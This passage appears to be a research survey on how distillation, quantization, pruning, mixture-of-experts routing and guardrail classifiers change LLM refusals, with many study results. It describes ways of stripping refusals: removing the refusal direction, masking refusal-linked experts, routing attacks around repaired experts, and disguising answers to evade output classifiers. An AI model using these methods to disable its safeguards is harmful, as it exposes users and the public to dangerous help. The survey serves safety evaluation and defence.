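Harmless training data can be enough to weaken refusals. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, took three small models that already refused harmful requests and distilled each from a larger model of the same make: Llama from 8B to 3B, Gemma from 9B to 2B, and Qwen2.5 from 7B to 3B. The data was Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers. Training minimized this loss:

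L = 0.5 × L_CE + 0.5 × L_KD

L_CE is large when the student gives the reference answer a low probability, and L_KD is large when the student's next-token probabilities differ from the teacher's. On harmless examples, neither term directly penalizes the student for no longer refusing harmful requests.

The team trained each student once on plain text and once in the chat format, which adds special markers to show who is speaking. It then measured attack success rates on four sets of harmful requests, always in the chat format. The two sets that cover the widest range of harms gave these results:

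| Student | Test set | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

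Every student became less safe when it trained in the chat format. Training on plain text reduced safety much less, except for Llama on HarmBench, but the students trained on it also improved less at following instructions.

Budathoki and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the format of the student's examples, but their follow-up test fits that explanation poorly. When the student used the chat format and the teacher saw plain text, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 18.3%, close to where it started. It reached 51.4% only when both models used the chat format. The combination seems to matter, but the reason is still unclear.

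The six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 all started as Qwen or Llama models, according to *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). A fair test of how distillation changed them therefore needs to include the original Qwen or Llama model as well as R1. An early comparison, *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta and Ugarte, 2025), included neither. It ran 1,260 test prompts and found that the 70B version of R1 gave unsafe answers 12% of the time, compared with 1.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Those models come from different developers, so distillation is only one possible cause of the difference. The Huawei comparison described earlier is more informative because it tested the 70B Llama model before and after distillation.

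Distillation can also improve one safety behaviour while damaging another. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-trained ones and found several differences, most of which a refusal test alone would miss. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced somewhat more toxic text (20.3% against 17.7%) and agreed with stereotypes about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%). They leaked less private information (5.1% against 22.4% in one test) but refused far too many harmless questions about ethics.

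### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their basic experiment. The researchers instructed a teacher to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and trained a student on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes said cats, and sometimes wrote in a cat-loving style as well. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and researchers have also found it in small Qwen and Gemma models.

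Cloud and colleagues saw the effect mainly when teacher and student started from the same base model. A plausible reason is that models with the same starting weights store behaviour in similar ways, so training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves its other behaviour toward the teacher's.

Through this process, harmless data could in principle pass on a teacher's caution as well as a willingness to help with fraud, which a filter that checks the training examples would not catch. However, a flagship and its smaller version usually start from different weights, so a developer should not count on the flagship's caution passing to the small model unaided. In experiments by Budathoki and colleagues, students became less safe even though their teachers were safety-trained. The effect may also be narrower than it first seemed. As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is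 a LoRA Artifact* links it to LoRA, a form of training that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

### Pruning and the refusal direction

Earlier work had found that quantized models stay safer than pruned ones, and Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to explain why. They relied on a 2024 discovery that a single direction in a model's internal states largely controls whether it refuses. To find the direction, researchers average the internal states over harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones:

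r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Adding the refusal direction to a model's state makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. Chhabra and Khalili compressed Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and compared the refusal directions before and after by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Quantized models scored between 0.99 and 0.996, while models with half their weights pruned scored between 0.34 and 0.90. They concluded that quantization preserves safety better because it preserves the refusal direction.

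The attack tests support part of this account. They cover pruned models only:

| Model and pruning method | Cosine with original direction | Plain harmful requests answered | Success with adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, unpruned | – | 16% | 9% |
| Llama 2, smallest weights removed | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 2, Wanda with refusals | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Llama 2, Wanda with ordinary instructions | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
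| Llama 3, unpruned | – | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3, Wanda with refusals | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3, Wanda with ordinary instructions | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |

Wanda is a pruning method that ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the signal passing through it, which it measures on sample text. Both models were safer when pruned using samples of refused harmful requests than when pruned using ordinary instructions, even though the refusal direction moved further. The choice of sample text therefore predicted safety better than the cosine measure of how far the refusal direction moved.

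A model can also keep its refusal direction and still stop refusing. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found cosines above 0.97 in every quantized model he probed, including some that had stopped refusing most harmful requests. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, objects that a high cosine means little without the sample size, because two estimates of the same direction from different prompts can agree almost perfectly. This objection is weaker against Chhabra and Khalili's figure of 0.996, because they used 128 prompts of each kind and Varshney calculates that the expected agreement is below 0.996 even with 256. Varshney did detect a shift in a small Qwen model quantized to 4 bits, where the cosine was 0.965.

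Removing whole layers does more obvious harm. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), it cut the refusal rate for unsafe prompts in every model family tested, from 66–97% to 29–51%. One possible reason is that refusal can depend on very few parts of the network. To spread it out, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, gradually removed the neurons that refusal depends on most while training the rest of the model to refuse without them. In four models, this made attacks that work by pruning much less successful, cutting success rates by up to 90% for some attacks.

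### Why an average can hide changed refusals

Rounding mostly affects decisions that were already close. Suppose a model gives each request an internal danger score and refuses if the score is at least 50. A developer tests it on 1,000 harmful prompts:

- 880 score above 55, and the model refuses them;
- 30 score 51, and the model just refuses them;
- 30 score 49, and the model just answers them;
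- 60 score below 45, and the model answers them.

The model refuses 910 of the 1,000 prompts, or 91%. Quantization then moves each score by two points, up or down with equal probability. On average, 15 of the harmful prompts at 51 fall below the threshold and get an answer, while 15 of the prompts at 49 rise above it and get a refusal. The refusal rate is still 91%, but half of the borderline prompts now get the opposite result.

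The average refusal rate changes only if the borderline prompts are unevenly split around the refusal threshold. With 50 of them at 51 and 10 at 49, the model would start at 93%, lose 25 refusals, gain 5, and end at 91%. Heavy safety training could produce this imbalance by pushing most harmful prompts just above the refusal threshold.

If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a prompt at distance m from the threshold changes sides with probability Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is about 16% at one σ, 2% at two and 0.1% at three. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested this formula on reward models, which score other models' answers, and found that 88.9% to 100% of changed decisions lay within two σ of the threshold. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found a similar concentration in a model that answers decision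 questions. The 16.3% of questions it was least sure about accounted for at least 86% of the changes in every quantized version. *QuantiBias* (2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why some models kept refusing as precision fell while their open-ended answers became more biased.

Refusals show the pattern too. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured refusals of 520 harmful requests after rounding the KV cache, a model's stored record of the conversation so far, instead of its weights:

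| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 94.2% | 91.9% | 47.7% | 14.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 92.9% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 40.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 63.3% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 17.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7% | 73.3% | 72.7% | 77.5% | 6.5% |

Quantizing Mistral-7B to 4 bits lowered its refusal rate by only 1.2 points, but the model answered about 50 of the prompts it had previously refused (15.2%) and refused about 44 that it had previously answered. Gemma, which refused almost everything by a wide margin before quantization, hardly changed until 2 bits, where refusals collapsed in all five models.

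### The same bit width, different results

Random noise does not explain everything, because rounding the same weights in the same way always produces the same errors. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, quantized three models of 3B to 4B parameters to test whether the pattern of errors matters as well as their size. At 8 bits, in a test that started the reply for the model, the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rates did not measurably change, as the example predicts.

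Quantizing to 4 bits shifted two models in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B more often continued a harmful reply that Kaya had started for it, 24.2% of the time instead of 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks, 34.8% instead of 45.0%, but it also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

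Kaya then made versions of both models with artificial errors of the same size. Shuffled or random errors moved the rates up in some versions and down in others, and the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated shift, and doubling them enlarged it. A particular set of rounding errors can therefore shift many borderline prompts in the same direction, so a developer cannot assume the changes will cancel out.

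Studies still disagree on how much quantization weakens refusals. Kadadekar tested 51 combinations of model and precision and found ten quantized versions whose refusal rates fell by 11 to 68 points while answer quality held steady or improved. The largest drops were in Llama-3.2-1B under AWQ and GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. An AI judge scored these drops lower, at 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. For Llama-3.2-3B, Kadadekar reports drops of more than 20 points under both methods, while Kaya found no significant shift under AWQ and slightly less compliance under GPTQ. The two studies used different prompts and software, and Kaya's results suggest that two AWQ versions of the same model could behave differently. The studies agree more closely on Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format that changed judged refusal rates by less than three points in Kadadekar's tests and produced no significant shift in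 Kaya's.

Measurement errors can exaggerate the safety loss from quantization in very small models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with fewer than 2B parameters. The study's first refusal detector, which looked for stock phrases at the start of a reply, caught only a third of the refusals that human readers identified in a sample chosen partly to expose its failures. It missed some because one model family's replies used curly apostrophes. With a corrected detector, refusals fell by an average of 4.7 points at 4 bits, but harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points after calibration against human labels. In one 1.7B model, however, 28% of harmful prompts changed outcome.

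*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) also found, across 24 settings, that the effects of each method depended on the model. A provider that tests its flagship at full precision and serves a 4-bit copy should therefore test that exact copy. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows, and comparing the quantized model directly with the original in any case. All these experiments used open models, mostly below 10 billion parameters, so they give little indication of how much a commercial provider's quantization changes refusals.

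### Repairing the smaller model

Chhabra and Khalili tried to repair each pruned model without retraining by strengthening the original refusal direction in one layer. For the Llama 2 model with its smallest weights removed, this cut the share of plain harmful requests that the model answered from 60% to about 48%, which is still three times the original model's 16%.

Retraining works better. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, give the same prompts to the original model and its quantized copy, and label the original's reply as the better one. They then estimate how strongly each weight affects the replies and adjust only the most influential 60%, so that the copy becomes more likely to give the original's reply. The original Llama 2 7B answered 0.3% of a set of harmful requests. The quantized copies had these rates:

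| Precision | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA | Q-resafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% | 1.6% |
| 4 bits | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| 3 bits | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% | 5.9% |
| 2 bits | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% | 12.4% |

The first three methods also train the model on ordinary conversations. That training probably caused most of the loss of safety at 8 and 4 bits, because the rates were already high at 8 bits and barely rose at 4. In another test, Q-resafe reduced the QLoRA model's rate to 2.4% in 1.2 GPU-hours. Applying the same kind of preference training to the whole model achieved the same rate in 3.8 GPU-hours. Training the model on examples of good replies took 3.4 GPU-hours and left the rate at 26.9%.

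These figures do not measure over-refusal (refusing harmless prompts), which retraining can restore along with refusals of unsafe prompts. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, the Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones before pruning. After pruning, retraining on a mixture that included safety examples restored both rates, even with only a million tokens of training text. Retraining without safety examples left the model refusing 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

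A student does not have to copy that caution. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher steered so strongly toward refusal that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Its students learned refusal from it without over-refusing the same instructions. However, these were ordinary requests, and a harder test would use harmless questions that look dangerous, like the technician's question about the chemistry storeroom.

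## Studies of safety inside mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model sends each token through only a few of its experts, which saves computation without shrinking the model. Most recent open models use this design, as Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues note in *SafeStart* (2026). A dense model uses every weight for every token, but an MoE model can send a harmful request along different paths, and safety training may have worked better on some of these paths than on others.

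### How the gate chooses experts

For each token, the gate in an MoE layer gives every expert a score, usually on a scale where all the scores add up to 1. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a weight based on its score:

y(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) · fᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Here x is the model's internal representation of the token, fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and wᵢ(x) is its weight. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and k is 2. The layer runs only the two experts with the highest scores. Some models use the scores directly as weights, so the two outputs get weights of 0.50 and 0.30. Others rescale the weights to add up to 1, which gives 0.625 and 0.375. Whether a model rescales its weights matters when a provider lowers k to save money.

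An MoE model has two sizes. Its total parameters are all the weights the provider stores, and its active parameters are the ones that process any one token. *SAFEx* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mixtral-8x7B runs two of its eight experts in each layer and has 46.7 billion total and 12.9 billion active parameters. Those figures imply that one expert per layer, added up across all layers, holds about 5.6 billion parameters, and that the parts every token uses hold about 1.6 billion. The "A3B" in Qwen3-30B-A3B means about 3 billion active parameters. That model is nearly as large as a dense 32B model but uses about a tenth as many weights per token.

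An MoE model has too many possible paths to check one by one, so any test only samples them. OLMoE, a small open model, picks 8 of 64 experts in each layer, which it can do in 64! / (8! × 56!) = 4,426,165,368 ways. With 16 such layers, there are about 10¹⁵⁴ conceivable paths for each token. This count doesn't measure risk, because most of these combinations probably never occur, and many of those that do must give similar results.

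### Refusals that depend on a few experts

Lai and colleagues looked for the experts that a model relies on when it refuses. They collected harmful requests, jailbreak versions of those requests, and harmless requests, and measured how often the model used each expert on each group:

usage of expert e = tokens for which the gate chose e / all tokens

Because a single sample of prompts could give a misleading ranking of experts, the team drew several samples and kept only the experts that were among the most used in every one. The team treated an expert as a likely source of refusals if it was kept for plain harmful requests, which the models mostly refused, but not for jailbreaks. The team then stopped the gate from choosing those experts, without changing the weights.

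| Model | Experts disabled | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals of jailbreaks, all experts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

The 12 experts masked in Qwen3 are about 0.2% of its 6,144. Masking them lowered the refusal rate by 22 percentage points (written as "22%" in *SAFEx*), or 23.5% of the original refusals. The model still refused 71.6% of the requests. These experts were also among the most heavily used on harmful requests, and the masking results include no comparison with experts used equally often that have no link to refusal. Some of the drop may therefore have come from removing heavily used parts of the model.

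Several later papers that Potraghloo and colleagues cite report that someone who controls a model's internals can remove refusals by interfering with a few experts or gates. Marbut and Wheeler (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that refusal is spread unevenly across the parts of three open models and that the internal signals for refusal differ from the pattern of expert use. Counting how often a model uses each expert would therefore miss part of what makes it refuse.

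### Are dense models safer?

Lai and colleagues conclude that MoE models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks than dense ones. Their clearest evidence is that jailbreaks cut the refusal rate of the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B by 48.4 points and that of the dense Qwen3-32B by 27.8. Without jailbreaks, the two models had similar refusal rates (93.6% and 92.6%), as did the older Qwen pair (87.4% for the MoE model, 88.0% for the dense one) and the Mistral pair (70.8% and 69.8%).

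Other tests do not suggest that MoE models are generally less safe. In the Huawei comparison described earlier, Li and colleagues also tested the same two Qwen3 models on SORRY-Bench, and the MoE model was slightly safer with reasoning on or off. The safest of the 32 models they tested, GPT-OSS-20B, is also an MoE model. In Pal's study, DeepSeek-V3 failed about as often under jailbreak templates as the dense 72B Qwen model, although Mixtral did much worse.

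The differences among MoE models are far larger than any of these gaps. Potraghloo and colleagues gave seven MoE models the same 472 harmful requests inside a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse. GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to 6.6% of them and Moonlight-16B to 86.9%. The spread is so wide that training probably matters more than architecture. To measure the effect of architecture itself, a study would need to train a dense and an MoE model on the same data with the same safety examples, and none of these studies did.

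### Safety training that only changes the path

Safety training can make an MoE model pass a jailbreak test without fixing the experts that made it fail. Suppose a layer has two experts. On a certain jailbreak, expert A pushes the model toward refusing, expert B pushes it toward answering, and the gate selects B. If the developer trains the whole model to refuse that jailbreak, the attack success rate can fall because training changes B or because it changes the gate to select A. Once the gate stops selecting B for these prompts, training on them no longer changes B, so a different jailbreak that is routed to B could still work.

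Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They gave OLMoE ordinary safety training, in which every weight can change. They then made the trained model process each jailbreak prompt with the experts the original model would have chosen, and let it generate its reply normally. If training had repaired the experts, using the old choices should reduce the share of harmless replies only slightly. The table gives this share, and its last two columns cover their own method, RASA.

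| Jailbreak | Untrained | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, old expert choices | RASA | RASA, old expert choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

Restoring the gate's old choices removed between 51% and 73% of the improvement from ordinary training. The rest remained, so ordinary training had partly repaired the experts. The comparison with RASA is imperfect because ordinary training had moved the gate five to nine times as far from its original behavior as RASA had. Restoring the old choices therefore disrupted the ordinarily trained model much more, and a mismatch between its retrained experts and the old gate could account for some of its failures.

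RASA is an attempt to repair the weak experts directly. It repeats four steps:

1. Pair each harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version that it answers, and drop any pair that no longer fits this description.
2. For each expert, subtract its usage on the plain requests from its usage on the jailbreaks. An expert active on 30% of the jailbreaks and 10% of the plain requests scores 0.20. Select the highest scorers, roughly 10–15% of the experts in each layer.
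3. Freeze the gate and train only the selected experts to refuse the jailbreaks.
4. Freeze the experts and train the gate to spread jailbreaks across them in the same way as it spreads the plain requests.

In *SAFEx*, Lai and colleagues use the term "safety-critical experts" to mean experts that a model uses when it refuses. Liang and colleagues give the term nearly the opposite meaning, experts that a model uses more when a jailbreak succeeds.

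Liang and colleagues also ran the kind of control that *SAFEx* lacks, comparing the repaired experts with an equal number of random ones. Restoring the original weights in the repaired experts cut harmless replies from 100% to 31%, while doing the same in the random experts cut them only to 92%. Copying just the repaired experts into the untrained model raised harmless replies from 10% to 74%. These results are good evidence that the method finds experts that matter for safety.

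After training on all three jailbreaks together, OLMoE gave harmless replies 98% to 100% of the time, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's rate rose from 4–9% to 100%. Liang and colleagues report that the method also works on Mixtral. The same Qwen model had resisted 90% of prompts in the tests by Potraghloo and colleagues, but Liang and colleagues had picked jailbreaks that worked well on these models. Their test requests were new, but used the same types of jailbreak as the training. Protection against new types was inconsistent, and Qwen trained only on Persuasion gave no harmless replies to FlipAttack. An attack designed to steer prompts away from the repaired experts succeeded against OLMoE 12% of the time, compared with 60% after ordinary training. Attackers who adapted over several turns still succeeded in roughly half of their attempts.

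RASA changed most scores in mathematics, science and general knowledge by no more than four points, but it made the models more cautious. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, Qwen's refusals rose from 5% to 24% and OLMoE's from 17% to 24% after training on all three jailbreaks. After ordinary safety training, refusal rates were between 50% and 97%. Liang and colleagues did not test models at the scale of the leading commercial ones, and they relied mainly on one AI judge.

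### Keeping the gate stable during later training

A provider may take a safe MoE model and train it further for a particular job, which can also change the gate. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

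drift = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Drift measures how much the gate's scores for the experts on a given harmful request change after further training. If the scores for two experts go from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5, the drift is 0.19; if they stay the same, it is zero. In three models, drift and harmful answers rose together during training, even when the training data was harmless.

Their remedy, SafeMoE, records the original model's scores on 100 harmful requests. After each pass through the new training data, it briefly trains the model to bring its scores back toward the recorded ones. The team tested SafeMoE on eight models with 7 to 141 billion parameters, using training data that included harmful examples. When OLMoE was trained on such data to summarize conversations, its share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 62%. With SafeMoE, the share rose only to 5%, the summaries scored almost as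 well (48.9 instead of 49.3), and training took about 2% longer. Protection was weaker when OLMoE was trained to write database queries, where SafeMoE reduced harmful answers from 64% to 17%. After training on only harmful examples, the five largest models gave harmful answers 67% to 84% of the time, and SafeMoE reduced this to between 2% and 8%.

These results also strengthen the case that the gate matters, because limiting its drift prevented most of the harm. In tests by Liang and colleagues, SafeMoE barely helped against jailbreaks, and only 8% to 13% of Qwen's replies were harmless. Kim and colleagues built SafeMoE to preserve the original gate's behavior, not to stop jailbreaks, and the original Qwen model already failed on the ones tested.

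Developers may also be able to make use of the separation between experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method that moves hazardous knowledge into experts that a provider can remove. In Qwen3.5, the method cut the score on a test of dangerous biology knowledge from 83.2% to 32.4%, but it also lowered the general knowledge score from 82.4% to 77.2%. RMU, another method for removing knowledge, cut the biology score only to 44.1% but caused no loss of general knowledge. These scores measure what the model knows, so they do not show whether it would refuse a dangerous request.

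### Running fewer experts to save money

A provider can make an MoE model faster by lowering k, so that each token passes through fewer experts. In popular serving software this takes one line of configuration. Potraghloo and colleagues tested what happens to refusals when a model keeps about two-thirds of the experts it would normally use. These are the rates of harmful answers to the 472 requests inside the jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse:

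| Model | Experts per token | Normal | With fewer experts | Rescales weights to a fixed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 → 3 | 46.6% | 65.0% | no |
| OLMoE | 8 → 6 | 24.2% | 33.7% | no |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 → 4 | 43.6% | 50.2% | no |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 6 → 4 | 41.7% | 42.5% | yes |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 → 3 | 6.6% | 6.0% | yes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 → 6 | 10.0% | 5.8% | yes |
| Moonlight-16B | 6 → 4 | 86.9% | 81.6% | yes |

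Only the models that do not rescale their weights became significantly less safe. In the example with four experts, going from two experts to one in such a model would reduce the combined weight from 0.80 to 0.50, so the experts would contribute less to the layer's output. A model that rescales would keep the total at 1. To test whether the lower weight explthe loss of safety, the team lowered the weight without removing any experts, which made all three affected models less safe. Removing experts while keeping the weight constant made only Qwen1.5-MoE less safe.

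The usual quality checks would not have revealed the problem, because scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by less than two points. When two human reviewers counted only clearly harmful answers, they confirmed the largest effect but put it at 13.6 points instead of 18.4. By the same standard, the increase in DeepSeek-V2-Lite was only 2.5 points and could be due to chance. Qwen1.5-MoE showed no net change on plain requests.

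Most of the damage happened at the start of the reply. Of the 101 replies from Qwen1.5-MoE that became harmful, 92 already differed from the originals at the first token. The team's fix, SafeStart, therefore runs the normal number of experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, and fewer after that. With SafeStart, the change in harmful answers in the three affected models shrank to between −0.6 and +1.3 points. It kept at least 85% of the speed gain when the server handled 8 or 32 requests at a time, but it protected less well against some jailbreaks that change how a reply begins or delay the harmful part.

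A provider can also shrink the model by permanently deleting or merging experts. Potraghloo and colleagues cite work that found this also reduced safety.

### When other users' requests affect an answer

Servers process several users' requests together in a batch. Some methods of speeding up an MoE model steer tokens toward experts that the batch is already using, or limit how many different experts a batch can use, so one user's request can change which experts process another's. With these methods, a safety test that sends prompts one at a time may use different experts than the same prompts would on a busy server.

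Even without such methods, a model can give different answers to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why setting the temperature to zero does not prevent this. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable next token, so identical calculations would give identical text. But computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The order the software uses varies with the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the tiny difference in results can change which one the model picks, and the text diverges from there.

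Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B-A22B, an MoE model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 responses, but then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers varied because the order in which the software added numbers depended on the batch size. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, that software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. The cause is not specific to MoE models, and the experiment measured differences in wording, not safety.

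In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) found that changing the batch appeared to alter 0.51% of results on safety prompts in three small models. Kadadekar checked 63 of the altered results by hand and judged only 17 to be real changes in behavior, which put the true rate at about 0.16%. The rest were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. In a wider test of 15 models, the automatically scored rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, with 159 changes toward refusing and 81 toward answering. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspect cases, 22 changed again on standard software and none changed on software that fixes the order of addition.

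He also varied which other requests shared the batch and found no overall effect, though the test could have missed an effect smaller than 4.7 points. Of the 31 replies that changed, 28 became less safe, but he could confirm in only 22% of cases that the requests had run together. The known effect of ordinary batching on refusals is therefore tiny compared with the effect of running fewer experts. However, the models he names are all small and dense, so his results do not cover MoE models whose choice of experts depends on the batch.

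## Tests of classifier guardrails across models

A guardrail classifier is separate from the model, so a provider could use the same one on every tier to try to make up for a cheaper model's weaker refusals. How well that works depends largely on what the classifier takes as input.

### Text classifiers and activation classifiers

A text classifier reads the user's request, the model's answer or both, and estimates how likely they are to be harmful. Developers often make one by training a small language model on conversations labelled harmful or harmless. An engineer can attach it to any model that produces text. A classifier that reads only requests gives a request the same score whichever model answers it, but the accuracy of one that reads answers can change from one model to another.

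The simplest activation classifier is a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's internal values, called activations, by a weight and adds up the results:

p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. The developer runs examples labelled harmful or harmless through the model, records h for each, and finds the w and b that best separate the two groups. Probes need almost no extra computation because the model has already computed h. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the smaller Gemma 3 4B as a text classifier would take about 8 billion.

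A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) worked with a 7B Qwen model that has 3,584 activations per layer and a 14B one that has 5,120, so a probe for one has the wrong number of weights for the other. Even models with the same number of activations can use them differently. A text classifier therefore transfers if it stays accurate when another model writes the answers, whereas a probe transfers if its old weights still work on a close relative of the same size or can be translated for a different model. Otherwise, the developer has to fit a new probe.

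### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained text classifiers from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution. Under the chemistry rules, for example, a model may explain the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones. The training had four steps:

1. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote requests and answers covering both parts of the list.
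2. The team varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques.
3. A model wrote further attacks based on descriptions of known techniques.
4. The team trained one classifier on requests and another on answers, adding ordinary conversations to limit false alarms.

The output classifier predicts after every token whether the whole answer will be harmful, and stops the answer if its score passes a threshold. The classifier does not need examples from the model it protects, so it is easier to reuse on another model.

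Anthropic first built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used them to protect the same model. It then paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

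The second version used classifiers built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to protect a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet from questions about chemical weapons. In an automated test that included new kinds of jailbreak, the attack success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and computation rose by 23.7%. A classifier built from a small model can therefore protect a larger one. But when Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data, the larger ones caught more attacks at the same false-alarm rate. A provider that gave its cheap tier a smaller classifier to save money would probably weaken that tier's protection.

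One report in the outside test looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A similar error could make the same classifier fail on one tier and work on another.

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that attackers could get past the older design by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the request. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. To reduce compute, they then added a first classifier that needs less of it, so that the exchange classifier runs only on what the first one flags. In the final version, this first classifier is a linear probe.

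The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply to whole conversations. If an answer starts harmlessly and turns harmful later, ordinary training would push the probe to flag the harmless start too. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word could not trigger a block.

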